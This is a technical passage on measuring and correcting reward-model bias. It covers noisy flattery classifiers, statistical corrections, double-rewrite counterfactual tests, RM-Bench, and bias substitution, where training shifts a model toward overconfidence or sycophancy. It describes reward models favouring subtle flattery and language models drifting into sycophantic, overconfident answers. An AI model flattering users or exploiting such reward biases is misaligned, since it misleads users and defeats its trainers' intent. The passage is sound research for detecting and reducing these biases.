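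The developer should also report the error rates separately by preference label, prompt type and reward score, because overall figures can hide large differences between groups. The previous section's other classifier caught 75% of flattering responses and wrongly flagged 10% of plain ones. False alarms made up only 17% of all its flags but 76% of its flags on bad responses. Splitting the sample makes the estimates less precise. In our example, the margin of error grows to about 4 percentage points with 250 unflagged responses per preference label, and to about 10 with 50 per group.

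It therefore makes sense to label extra responses where mistakes would do the most damage, such as unflagged responses with high scores. In the example, the reward model gives subtle flattery 1 point and plain responses 0. Fifty unflagged responses with a score of 1 would all be flattering, compared with about seven out of fifty drawn at random. The developer has to record each response's chance of selection to correct overall estimates for the uneven sampling.

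### Comparing the scores of missed and caught flattery

The same hand labels can reveal whether the classifier's errors are related to the score. In the example, the 71 missed cases have an average score of 1, and the 500 caught ones have an average of 1/7. Real differences will be smaller. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, the standard error of the difference is

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{1}{71} + \frac{1}{500}} \approx 0.06,$$

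so an observed difference below about 0.12 could easily be chance. If the classifier also raises false alarms, the developer should compare their scores with those of the plain responses it left unflagged. For a conditional penalty, both comparisons have to be made within each preference label.

A developer should make these comparisons both before and after training. In the example, the flattery that the classifier missed at first scored the same as the flattery it caught. The penalty then lowered the scores of overt flattery only, so the classifier's errors became related to the score during training.

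The error rates can also change after a language model trains on the scores. In the previous section's calculation, subtle flattery grew to 39% of responses, so a new sample of 500 unflagged responses would contain about 275 flattering ones instead of 71.

### Why overall accuracy is the wrong figure

The classifier that misses subtle flattery labels 90% of the responses correctly, but its labels hide a gap of 0.357 between the average scores of flattering and plain responses. The classifier that catches 75% of flattery is 84% accurate, but if its errors are unrelated to the score, a measured gap of zero can be trusted.

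Researchers who analyse text with machine-made labels have the same problem. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) gives a case in which the labels were 90% accurate but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025), a review of such analyses, attributes these failures to predictions that distort the relationships between variables and to analyses that ignore the predictions' uncertainty.

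Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021), in *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, tested how well a classifier's accuracy predicts the error in a causal estimate. They generated texts that reflected a hidden confounder. The true effect of the treatment on the outcome was 0.1, but an analysis that ignored the confounder would estimate −0.1. Two of their methods used a classifier to predict the treatment from the text, then matched or weighted cases by that prediction. Another predicted the confounder and corrected for the classifier's error rates. The table shows the correlation between accuracy and estimation error, so a negative number means more accurate classifiers tended to give better estimates.

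| | 16-word vocabulary | Topic model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on predicted treatment | −0.23 | −0.14 | 0.11 |
| Weighting by predicted treatment | −0.43 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Predicting the confounder, with correction | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.57 |

Accuracy was nearly useless for judging the first two methods once the text became more complex, but it remained informative for the third. A tone classifier is closer to the third, because it also replaces an unrecorded variable. However, the confounder classifier's errors were unrelated to the treatment and outcome by design. Accuracy can therefore be a reasonable guide when errors are independent of the score, but it can't be used to check that independence.

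### Corrections that use the error rates

The easiest correction is to tolerate a smaller gap. The hand-labelled samples give direct estimates of $a$ and $b$, the shares of flagged and unflagged responses that the classifier gets wrong. Lamy and colleagues prove that the true gap is at most $\tau$ exactly when the measured gap is at most

$$\tau' = \tau\,(1 - a - b).$$

For the 84% accurate classifier, a tolerance of 0.1 becomes 0.068 over all responses and 0.023 among the bad ones.

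Lamy and colleagues tested this on a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, after flipping 15% of the race labels at random. The tighter tolerance kept the true gap close to the intended limit and lowered accuracy only slightly, whereas the gap went well over the limit without it. The method also worked on law school data when the estimated noise rate was somewhat wrong.

This correction works only if the classifier's errors are unrelated to the score, so even the strictest tolerance would not reveal the subtle flattery that the classifier misses. Lamy and colleagues leave errors that depend on the individual case to future work.

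Matrix correction instead reconstructs how many responses of each true tone there are. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, adapt it from work by Judea Pearl. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of flattering responses that the classifier misses and $\delta$ the share of plain ones that it flags. If a group contains $n_1$ flagged and $n_0$ unflagged responses, the number that really flatter is

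$$\frac{(1-\delta)\,n_1 - \delta\,n_0}{1 - \epsilon - \delta}.$$

Applying this formula within each band of reward scores gives the score distribution for flattering responses, and a similar formula gives the distribution for plain responses.

The error rates must be shares of the truly flattering and truly plain responses. Wood-Doughty and colleagues instead define them as shares of the flagged and unflagged responses, which makes them $a$ and $b$ above. The 84% accurate classifier flags 3,600 of the 10,000 responses. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula correctly gives 4,000 flattering responses, but with $a$ and $b$ in their place it gives about 3,010.

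Small errors in the rates can also have large effects. The classifier flags 630 of the 5,000 bad responses, and with the true $\delta$ of 0.10 the formula correctly gives 200 flattering ones. If the developer estimates $\delta$ as 0.12, the formula gives 48, and at 0.13 the result is negative. Even with 500 hand-labelled plain responses, the margin of error for $\delta$ is 2.6 percentage points, so mistakes of this size are quite likely.

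Wood-Doughty and colleagues saw this instability in their 2018 experiments on synthetic data and Yelp reviews. The corrected estimates fluctuated enormously. They were often worse than the uncorrected ones on the synthetic data, where the classifier was almost perfect and left little to correct. The same type of correction was the best of the four methods in their 2021 experiments, probably because it needed only two error rates and usually had 5,000 labelled examples. In 2018 they had estimated separate rates for each combination of confounder and outcome from a small training set.

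Wood-Doughty and colleagues point out in the later paper that separate rates are necessary when errors depend on other variables. If a developer applied the overall rates to the classifier that misses subtle flattery, the corrected gap would still be zero, and the calculation would give −1,000 plain responses among those that score 1/7. A clearly negative count is a sign that the error rates are wrong for that group.

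### Training for the worst case

Serena Wang and colleagues, whose bound on hidden bias appeared in the previous section, also propose two training methods that allow for score-related errors. Both require the model to treat groups equally under every assignment of true groups consistent with what the developer knows about the errors.

Distributionally robust optimisation is the simpler of the two. It needs an upper limit $\gamma_z$ on the total variation distance between the responses that truly have tone $z$ and those that the classifier assigns to it. Adapted to average scores, the constraint for each tone is

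$$\max_{p:\ \mathrm{TV}(p,\,\hat p_z)\,\le\,\gamma_z} \big|\,\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \mathbb{E}[r]\,\big| \le \tau,$$

where $\hat p_z$ is the distribution of responses that the classifier assigns to tone $z$. If the limit on the distance is correct, the true group is one of the distributions under consideration, so the constraint holds for it too.

The other method, soft group assignment, uses more detailed information. Let $w(z \mid \tilde z, c)$ be the probability that a response with recorded tone $\tilde z$ in category $c$ really has tone $z$. Nobody knows these probabilities, but they must average to the shares found in the hand-labelled sample:

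$$\sum_c w(z \mid \tilde z, c)\,P(c \mid \tilde z) = P(z \mid \tilde z).$$

Training enforces the constraint for the worst $w$ that satisfies this equation. In Wang and colleagues' version, each category combines the classifier's decision with the correct answer. For a reward model, the categories could be score bands.

In the flattery example, the developer knows that a seventh of the unflagged responses flatter. The true gap is 0.357 if those are the highest-scoring unflagged responses, and −0.06 if they all score 0. The method would therefore show that a large gap is possible, even if nobody had compared the scores of missed and caught cases.

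Wang and colleagues tested both methods by predicting income from census data and default from credit data, after randomly changing between 10% and 50% of the group labels. Models that relied on the wrong labels violated the fairness constraints more as the noise grew, while both robust methods met them on average at every noise level. However, the robust models made more prediction errors, and distributionally robust optimisation generally did worse than soft assignment. Random changes are the mildest kind of error, so the experiments do not test the case where the classifier misses the highest-scoring cases. The guarantee covers that case, but only for an idealised version of soft assignment that is too slow to use in practice.

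These methods could harm a reward model if applied carelessly. Suppose half of the flagged and half of the unflagged responses are good, and an ideal reward model gives good responses 1 and bad ones 0. In the worst case that soft assignment considers, all 1,000 missed flattering responses are good, so the flattering average would be 0.625 and the plain average 0.417. Training with a tolerance below 0.21 would then push the model to score good and bad responses more alike, even though the model has no bias. Comparing only responses of equal quality avoids this problem, because the ideal model gives them all the same score and no assignment of tone can create a gap.

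### Combining machine labels with hand labels

Hand labels can also correct the estimated gap directly. The method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, called design-based supervised learning, replaces each machine label $\tilde Z_i$ with

$$\check Z_i = \tilde Z_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Z_i - \tilde Z_i).$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled response $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting it for hand labelling, and $Z_i$ is the hand label. The corrected labels equal the true ones on average, no matter how the classifier's errors arise. The method requires accurate hand labels and a known selection probability above zero for every response.

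The paper presents the method for machine-labelled outcomes, but it should also work for tone, because average scores by tone depend on sums of the labels:

$$\bar r_{\text{flattering}} = \frac{\sum_i \check Z_i\, r_i}{\sum_i \check Z_i}, \qquad \bar r_{\text{plain}} = \frac{\sum_i (1 - \check Z_i)\, r_i}{\sum_i (1 - \check Z_i)}.$$

In the example, people label 500 of the 7,000 unflagged responses, so $\pi_i = 1/14$. They find 71 cases of missed flattery among them. Each receives a corrected label of 14, so these labels add up to about 1,000, which matches the true number of missed cases. The estimated gap is about 0.36, with a range of about 0.29 to 0.43 due to sampling error.

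Prediction-powered inference, developed by Angelopoulos and others, uses the same idea. It computes an estimate from the machine labels, then adds the average error found in the hand-labelled sample. For instance, if the classifier flags 30% of all responses as flattery, and a random hand-labelled sample of 1,000 contains 100 missed cases and no false alarms, the corrected share is 40%. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) likewise argue in *Large Language Models* that economists who measure concepts with a language model should combine its labels with a small hand-labelled sample.

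The machine labels do not always help. In the example, weighting only the 1,000 hand-labelled responses would give a narrower range, from 0.32 to 0.39, because every plain response has the same score. Wood-Doughty and colleagues also found in 2021 that a simple analysis that did not use the text could match their classifier-based correction when about 200 of 10,000 examples were hand-labelled.

Using the corrected labels in a training penalty is riskier. The 71 missed cases would carry a quarter of the flattering group's total weight. A flexible reward model could lower its scores for those 71 responses without changing its scores for the rest of the subtle flattery. The final estimate of the gap should therefore come from hand-labelled responses that were not used in training.

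### Designing a proxy around the reward model

A proxy can be wrong about many individual responses and still give the right average score for each tone. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, train proxies for this purpose. Their proxy $\hat z$ is a number instead of a yes-or-no label. They state the condition for error rates and extend it to other fairness measures. For average scores, it would be

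$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat z\, r]}{\mathbb{E}[\hat z]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z\, r]}{\mathbb{E}[Z]} \quad \text{for every reward model } r \text{ in a chosen class}.$$

This is a form of multiaccuracy, which means being right on average in each of many groups. Whoever trains the proxy needs true labels, but developers who use it later do not.

The condition is hard to meet when the class includes every function a large language model can compute, because that is almost any function of a text, and only a proxy that is essentially always right satisfies the condition for all of them. The condition is much easier to meet if the reward model is a linear layer on a fixed representation. The proxy's errors then only have to average zero and be uncorrelated with each number in the representation. An ordinary linear regression of the hand labels on those numbers meets both requirements for the responses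 used to fit it. It will come close to meeting them for new responses only if there are many more hand labels than numbers in the representation, and large models use thousands of numbers. The guarantee no longer applies if training changes the representation.

Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, require multiaccuracy of the model instead of the proxy. Predictions must be right on average within each group, but the groups' averages can differ. If $f$ predicts quality $Q$ on a scale from 0 to 1 with mean squared error $M$, and the tone classifier mislabels a share $e$ of responses, then

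$$\big|\mathbb{E}[Z(f-Q)]\big| \le \big|\mathbb{E}[\tilde Z(f-Q)]\big| + \min\big(e,\ \sqrt{M e}\big).$$

With $e = 0.1$ and $M = 0.04$, the true bias can exceed the measured one by at most 0.063. This bound is an average over all responses, so if 40% of them flatter, it allows an average error of 0.16 per flattering response. An ideal model passes this test even when flattering responses are better on average, which is an advantage over a marginal penalty. But the test needs an independent measure of quality on the same scale as the predictions, and Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed scale.

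### Using several proxies

If hand labels are unavailable, agreement between proxies can take their place under strong assumptions. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, use three proxies whose errors are independent of one another given the true attribute. The probability of each pattern of labels is then

$$P(\tilde z_1, \tilde z_2, \tilde z_3) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(\tilde z_1 \mid z)\,P(\tilde z_2 \mid z)\,P(\tilde z_3 \mid z).$$

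If each proxy is better than guessing, the observed frequencies of the patterns determine the error rates and how common the attribute is. A version of matrix correction then gives the true gap.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on the same reoffending data, using three programs that guess race from names with an average accuracy of 69%. They measured the gap between racial groups in the predictions of seven models. Without correction, the estimates were off by 41 to 51% of the true gap. Correcting with one set of error rates for all predictions reduced this to 11 to 31%. Correcting with separate error rates for each predicted outcome, which allows the programs' errors to depend on the prediction, left the estimates off by 15 to 45%. For two of the seven models, this was slightly worse than no correction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption may fail within these smaller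 groups.

The method fails when the classifiers share a blind spot. For example, three tone classifiers that all catch overt flattery but miss subtle flattery might flag the same 3,000 of 10,000 responses. The formula would fit these frequencies perfectly with 30% flattery and no classifier errors, even if 40% of the responses actually flatter. A fourth classifier with the same blind spot would not help.

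Zhu and colleagues recommend using proxies trained on different data and suggest a chi-squared test as a rough check that their predictions are independent. But good proxies should agree because they detect the same attribute, so the test is meaningful only among responses with the same true tone, and identifying those again requires hand labels. A word list, a trained classifier and a language model judge probably share fewer errors than three judges built on similar models. Even then, people should read a sample of the responses that none of the proxies flags.

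### Choosing a correction

None of the works behind these corrections tests them on a reward model. The experiments described here used census, credit, education and criminal justice data, Yelp reviews and synthetic text. Wang and colleagues did train reward models in their work on the causal penalty, but they used word lists and text searches in the penalty without correcting for their errors. The formulas apply to reward models when their conditions hold, but we don't yet know how well the training methods work on a large reward model.

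Hand labels are the best choice for measuring the gap in a finished reward model because they allow for any kind of classifier error. The developer should weight them to account for each one's chance of selection, and add the machine labels only if that narrows the interval.

The developer should choose a correction for training by comparing the scores of missed and caught cases, and those of false alarms and other plain responses. If the scores in each pair are similar both before and after training, tightening the tolerance is enough. If they differ, the developer should first add the missed cases to the classifier's training data or instructions and then draw a fresh sample. If a difference remains, soft group assignment among responses of equal quality is the safest option. Matrix correction is mainly useful for attributes with more than two levels, where no single factor relates the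 measured gap to the true one, and it needs large hand-labelled samples. Using three proxies without hand labels is a last resort.

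## Testing the trained reward model by changing the attribute

A causal penalty compares different responses, so it checks counterfactual invariance only indirectly. After training, a developer can test this property directly by changing the tone of a response and scoring it again. The main difficulty is that a rewrite nearly always changes something else.

### Why a penalty near zero proves little

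Fawkes and Evans work through the smallest possible case, in which the attribute has two levels and so does the score. Each response then belongs to one of four types:

| | Score if flattering | Score if plain |
|---|---|---|
| Always high | High | High |
| Always low | Low | Low |
| Flattery helps | High | Low |
| Flattery hurts | Low | High |

A dataset contains only one version of each response, so it can't reveal the type. Suppose flattering and plain responses both score low with probability $p$, which makes the marginal penalty zero. If $s$ is the share of responses that are always low, the share whose score would survive a change of tone is

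$$1 - 2p + 2s, \qquad \max(0,\,2p-1) \le s \le p.$$

When half of all responses score low, the share of scores that would change with tone can be anything from 0 to 100%. At 0%, the reward model ignores tone. At 100%, a change of tone would change every score, with flattery raising half of them and lowering the rest. The penalty is zero across the whole range, although the reward model is fully invariant only at 0% ($s = p$). This doesn't show that training tends towards 100%, but the penalty wouldn't reveal it if it did.

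Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a score is exactly invariant only if it ignores everything the attribute influences. Tone can influence nearly every word of a response, so a useful reward model probably can't be exactly invariant to tone. It is more practical to measure how far the score moves when the attribute changes.

### Rewriting a response twice

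The simplest estimate of the effect of flattery is the reward model's average score for flattering responses minus its average for plain ones. This difference also includes the effects of everything else that differs between the two groups. Asking a language model to remove the flattery from a response gives a closer comparison, but it may also correct typos or tidy the formatting, and those changes may affect the score.

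Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, correct for these side effects by rewriting each response twice:

1. Label each response as flattering or plain.
2. Have a language model rewrite it in the opposite tone, with instructions to change nothing else.
3. Have the same language model rewrite the result back to the original tone.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract the plain one's score from the flattering one's.
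5. Average these differences over all responses.

The score of the original response plays no part in the estimate. An invented example shows why. A flattering response contains typos, which the language model corrects without being asked:

| | Tone | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Flattering | Yes | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | Plain | No | 2.5 |
| Second rewrite | Flattering | No | 3.5 |

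In this example, flattery adds 1 point to the score and correct spelling adds 1.5. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives $2.0 - 2.5 = -0.5$, which has the wrong sign because the first rewrite also corrected the spelling. Comparing the two rewrites gives $3.5 - 2.5 = 1.0$, which is the true effect of flattery.

The method rests on two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must follow the same distribution in both directions, and they must add to the score without interacting with the tone or with the content that rewriting leaves alone. If $g$ is the part of the score that depends on tone and unchanged content, and $h$ the part that depends on side effects $\xi$, then

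$$r = g(\text{tone}, \text{content}) + h(\xi).$$

The average of $h(\xi)$ is the same for both rewrites, so it cancels and leaves the effect of tone. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is then correct on average. They present these conditions as sufficient, not necessary.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same correction when they built their test pairs, which is why GPT-4o rewrote both responses in each pair. The correction is also cheap, as Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite each of 25,000 film reviews twice.

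### Experiments with a known answer

To check the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model, and added typos only to the reviews that did. The reward model was FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a public model based on Llama 3. One review that started with a vowel and had typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer started with a vowel, which also removed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore give the vowel an effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites, as the method does, gives 0.

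Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelt words grew. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In another experiment, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and used length as the attribute. Length should have little effect on whether a review counts as positive. They selected sets of about 9,000 reviews, from one with equal numbers of long and short reviews for each sentiment to one in which every positive review was long and every negative review was short. The naive estimate rose steeply as the correlation between length and sentiment increased. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly changed.

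The last of these sets contains no short positive reviews and no long negative ones, so a causal penalty could not have determined from it whether length matters. Rewriting still shows whether it does, because it creates the missing combinations.

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to public reward models. The naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than the double-rewrite ones, while those for sentiment were smaller. The researchers suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mostly an artefact of naive comparisons. NCSOFT meant its OffsetBias reward model to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length. The double-rewrite estimates show a smaller improvement on length than the naive ones, and a possible new bias against complex answers.

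A rewriting model told to lengthen an answer and change nothing else can only add words without adding content, so the estimated effect of length measures the reward for padding. A reward model could give no extra reward for padding and still score long answers higher because they tend to contain more detail.

### When the double rewrite fails

The correction fails if rewriting has different side effects in each direction. Suppose that GPT-4o drops a caveat whenever it adds flattery, and that the reward model gives 0.8 points for the caveat. In the example above, the plain rewrite keeps the caveat and still scores 2.5, but the flattering one scores 2.7 instead of 3.5, so the estimated effect of flattery falls from 1.0 to 0.2. If the reward model instead subtracted 0.8 points for the caveat, the estimate would rise to 1.8.

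This error sometimes produces different averages for responses that were originally flattering and those that were originally plain. If the original response is plain, the first rewrite adds flattery and drops the caveat. The second removes the flattery but is unlikely to restore the caveat. Neither rewrite then has the caveat, so the estimate is correct at 1.0. A developer should therefore report the two averages separately. A large difference can be genuine, but it is a good reason to read the rewrites and count the caveats. If the language model puts a caveat back whenever it removes flattery, both averages will be wrong by the same amount, and only reading the rewrites will reveal the problem.

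Some of the examples in Reber and colleagues' paper show this kind of error. When asked to make one answer negative, GPT-4o changed a list of what a criminal justice degree "is able to" do into a list of what it is "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. The method attributes the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, although the reward model may have scored the negative version lower simply because it was a bad answer. This is the largest difference among the ten sentiment examples from that dataset. Other attributes make no sense for some texts. For example, the rewrite of a neutral question about folding clothes to the same size contained the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

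Interactions are harder to notice. If flattery raises the score only in well-edited text, the double rewrite will show the full bonus even for rough originals, because both rewrites are well edited. This matters little if the language model in training already writes polished text.

The average can also hide opposite effects, just as the penalty can. If flattery adds a point to half of the responses and deducts a point from the other half, the average effect is zero. It helps to report the average for each prompt type, along with the typical size of the change, ignoring its sign. Rewriting produces some random variation even when the tone has no effect. To get a baseline, the developer can repeat the second rewrite and compare the two results, which have the same tone.

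### Including the flattery that the classifier misses

The test can miss the same cases as the training penalty. In the earlier example, overt flattery earned 1/7 of a point, while the subtle flattery that the classifier missed earned a full point. A language model told to "make this response flattering" will probably write something like "What a brilliant question!" The test would then find an effect of about 0.14 points, and the developer might conclude that the bias was nearly gone.

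The rewriting instructions should therefore describe each form of flattery separately. One could ask for open praise, another for a hint that the user knows more than most experts, and a third for a quietly lowered standard for the user's work. For the third, the developer has to check that the assessment stays the same, because a response that overlooks a mistake is worse in content as well as in tone.

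The problem would show up as a small effect for rewrites that the training classifier flags and a larger effect for those it doesn't. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, then 200 responses for each form give a margin of error of about 0.07 points, which is small enough to easily distinguish 0.14 from 1.

The classifier should not be used to choose the test responses. Using it to confirm that a rewrite is flattering would discard the flattering rewrites it misses, which are the cases that matter. Responses that were hand-labelled as flattering but missed by the classifier are a better starting point, because their flattery occurs naturally. The instructions for the second rewrite must specify the same subtle form of flattery, or the language model may replace it with open praise. If the reward model's training data included rewritten pairs, a different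 language model should write the test versions.

### Crossing style with correctness

A rewriting test measures how many points flattery adds to a score, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how much quality affects the score. A bonus of 0.3 points is harmless if correct answers lead incorrect ones by 5 points, but if they lead by only 0.2, it is enough to put a wrong answer ahead. A training penalty can also shrink all the scores, which reduces the measured effect without reducing flattery's influence relative to quality. A more informative test checks whether flattery can make a wrong answer outscore a right one.

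*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is such a test for length and formatting. It has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, maths, code and safety. Each prompt comes with a good and a bad response, and each response has three versions: a short one, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one in Markdown. *RM-Bench* groups the nine resulting comparisons per prompt by difficulty. In the easy comparisons, the good response has the more elaborate style. In the normal ones, the styles match, and in the hard ones, the bad response is more elaborate.

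The table shows some of their results from October 2024. The last column is the easy score minus the hard score.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| FsfairX | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% | 43.2 |
| OffsetBias | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% | 34.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |

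Skywork's reward model had the highest overall average but did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. The difference between the easy and hard scores measures bias better than the hard score alone, because a bias in the other direction also raises the hard score. SOLAR has the best hard score in the table because it favors plainer responses, and a penalty that overcorrects would have the same effect.

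More recent methods have improved on these figures. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared 500 pairs of Markdown and plain-text responses, found ten features that responded strongly and consistently to Markdown, and switched them off during scoring. Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average across six reward models. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so accuracy must have fallen on some of the other comparisons, as we would expect given that a style bonus helps on the easy ones.

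RM-Bench does not isolate style perfectly. The short versions are summaries, so they also leave out content. For general knowledge questions, they average 40 tokens, compared with 351 for the detailed versions. Removing Markdown was supposed to leave the content unchanged, but it reduced the average length of good responses to safety prompts from 385 to 172 tokens, which is more than Markdown symbols can account for.

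For flattery, a developer would need four versions of each answer: correct and flattering, correct and plain, incorrect and flattering, and incorrect and plain. The key comparison is between the incorrect flattering answer and the correct plain one. Comparing the correct flattering answer with the incorrect plain one would reveal any overcorrection.

### Whether another attribute takes over

A reward model can pass all of these tests for flattery and still lead to a worse language model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a developer removes one of a reward model's several biases. It compares a language model trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward, and classifies the result by how much the true quality of the responses changed and whether the average level of any other spurious attribute changed.

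| True quality | Other spurious attributes stay the same | Another spurious attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every test response is known. The proof uses a simple model. A reward adds up length, confidence and quality, each on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and the correction removes length. In the language model's own responses before training, length has a correlation of $\rho$ with quality and $\kappa$ with confidence, while confidence and quality are unrelated. If $\beta$ is the strength of the term that keeps the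 language model close to its starting point, then removing length from the reward changes the results of training by

$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\kappa}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, average quality falls by 0.5 if $\rho = 0.5$ and rises by 0.5 if $\rho = -0.5$. The reward model is identical in both cases, so any test on fixed responses, such as RM-Bench or a double rewrite on a fixed dataset, gives the same result.

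The definition of substitution covers any change in another spurious attribute, including a decrease, so it is broader than the name suggests. In the harmful case that Lamparth and colleagues use in the proof, $\kappa$ is 0.5, so confidence falls. A developer should therefore report the direction of each change as well as its size.

Their main experiment is closer to what people usually mean by substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The figures are averages over four runs:

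| Deduction per 100 tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Responses were shorter with the largest deduction, but trivia accuracy was also 15 points lower and stated confidence 4 points higher than without the deduction. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by 43 points, up from 24. How often the model abandoned correct answers under pressure from a user did not clearly change.

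The experiment shows that a length correction can do serious damage that a multiple-choice test misses. It provides weaker evidence that the training pressure moved from length to confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, and dropping caveats to save tokens could also make answers sound more certain. Unlike a causal penalty, the correction also subtracts a fixed amount for every token, which may well have created a bias against length instead of removing the bias toward it.

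Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to a causal penalty. They used five reward models to select the best of 64 responses to each prompt, with and without a published correction that subtracts the score expected for a response's length. On one set of prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses pooled together. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter responses. On maths problems, the correction lowered accuracy with one reward model from 71.5% to 67.9%.

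Selection and reinforcement learning both compare responses to the same prompt, so the bias matters within prompts. The usual causal penalty pools scores across prompts and has the same weakness. A second published correction removes a direction linked to length from the reward model's internal representation. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models on the first set of prompts.

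Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found that none reported enough to show that the bias had been reduced. They propose briefly training a language model with the original reward model and again with the corrected one, or using each reward model to select the best of several responses, and comparing the results. They recommend measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, starting from at least two different language models. They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores, because a correction that halves every score leaves the rankings unchanged but makes reinforcement learning proceed as if $\beta$ had doubled.

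The attributes to measure are those that correlate with the corrected one in the language model's own responses. For example, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A correction that favours short answers could therefore also favour sycophantic ones on such prompts.

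### Searching for attributes that nobody listed

A list of attributes to measure can only contain what someone thought of. *RewardExplainer* describes a way to extend it. A language model reads two responses, knowing which one the reward model scored higher, and suggests specific behaviours that might explain the difference. Another language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The first model then trains on these results to make suggestions that pass.

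Testing both directions gives some protection against side effects, even though each response is rewritten only once. Suppose the behaviour is worth $m$ points and every rewrite also changes the score by $e$, for example by correcting typos. Adding the behaviour changes the score by $m + e$, and removing it changes the score by $-m + e$. Both tests succeed only if $m > |e|$. As with the double rewrite, this protection fails if the side effects depend on the direction.

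For FsfairX, 48% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's and 21% of those from a method with a fixed list of attributes. From 50 pairs of responses scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the search produced six candidate biases:

- padding that repeats the same content
- formal or prestigious wording
- repeating details from the user's question
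- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- more decisive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

A penalty on flattery or length would miss most of these. Repeating the user's details is especially relevant because it can make a response seem attentive without praise.

A behaviour can pass both tests without being a bias. One suggestion was that the reward model favours answering the question directly before giving context. To test this, the rewriting model added "No—cattle cannot fly" to a muddled answer about whether cattle can fly, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit made the answer clearer and more correct, so much of the increase may be deserved. Someone still has to judge whether each suggested behaviour is a bias, ideally by having people compare the two versions without seeing the scores.

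Fine-tuning on pairs that target the six biases raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a test of resistance to superficial features from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on knowing the biases. The targeted pairs had a larger advantage on a second test, where they raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5% and ordinary data raised it to 70.1%.

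Lamparth and colleagues describe an automated audit of the Skywork reward model used in their length experiment. Of 17 candidate attributes, the reward model rewarded ten that a language model judge rated unfavourably, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. Confidence, the attribute that rose in their own experiment, was not among the ten.

A search on existing responses can miss behaviours that become common only during training. A developer should therefore repeat the search on pairs of responses, one from the language model trained with the original reward model and one from the model trained with the corrected version. If the corrected reward model scores the newer response higher but people don't prefer it, the developer should test the explainer's suggestions for that pair first.
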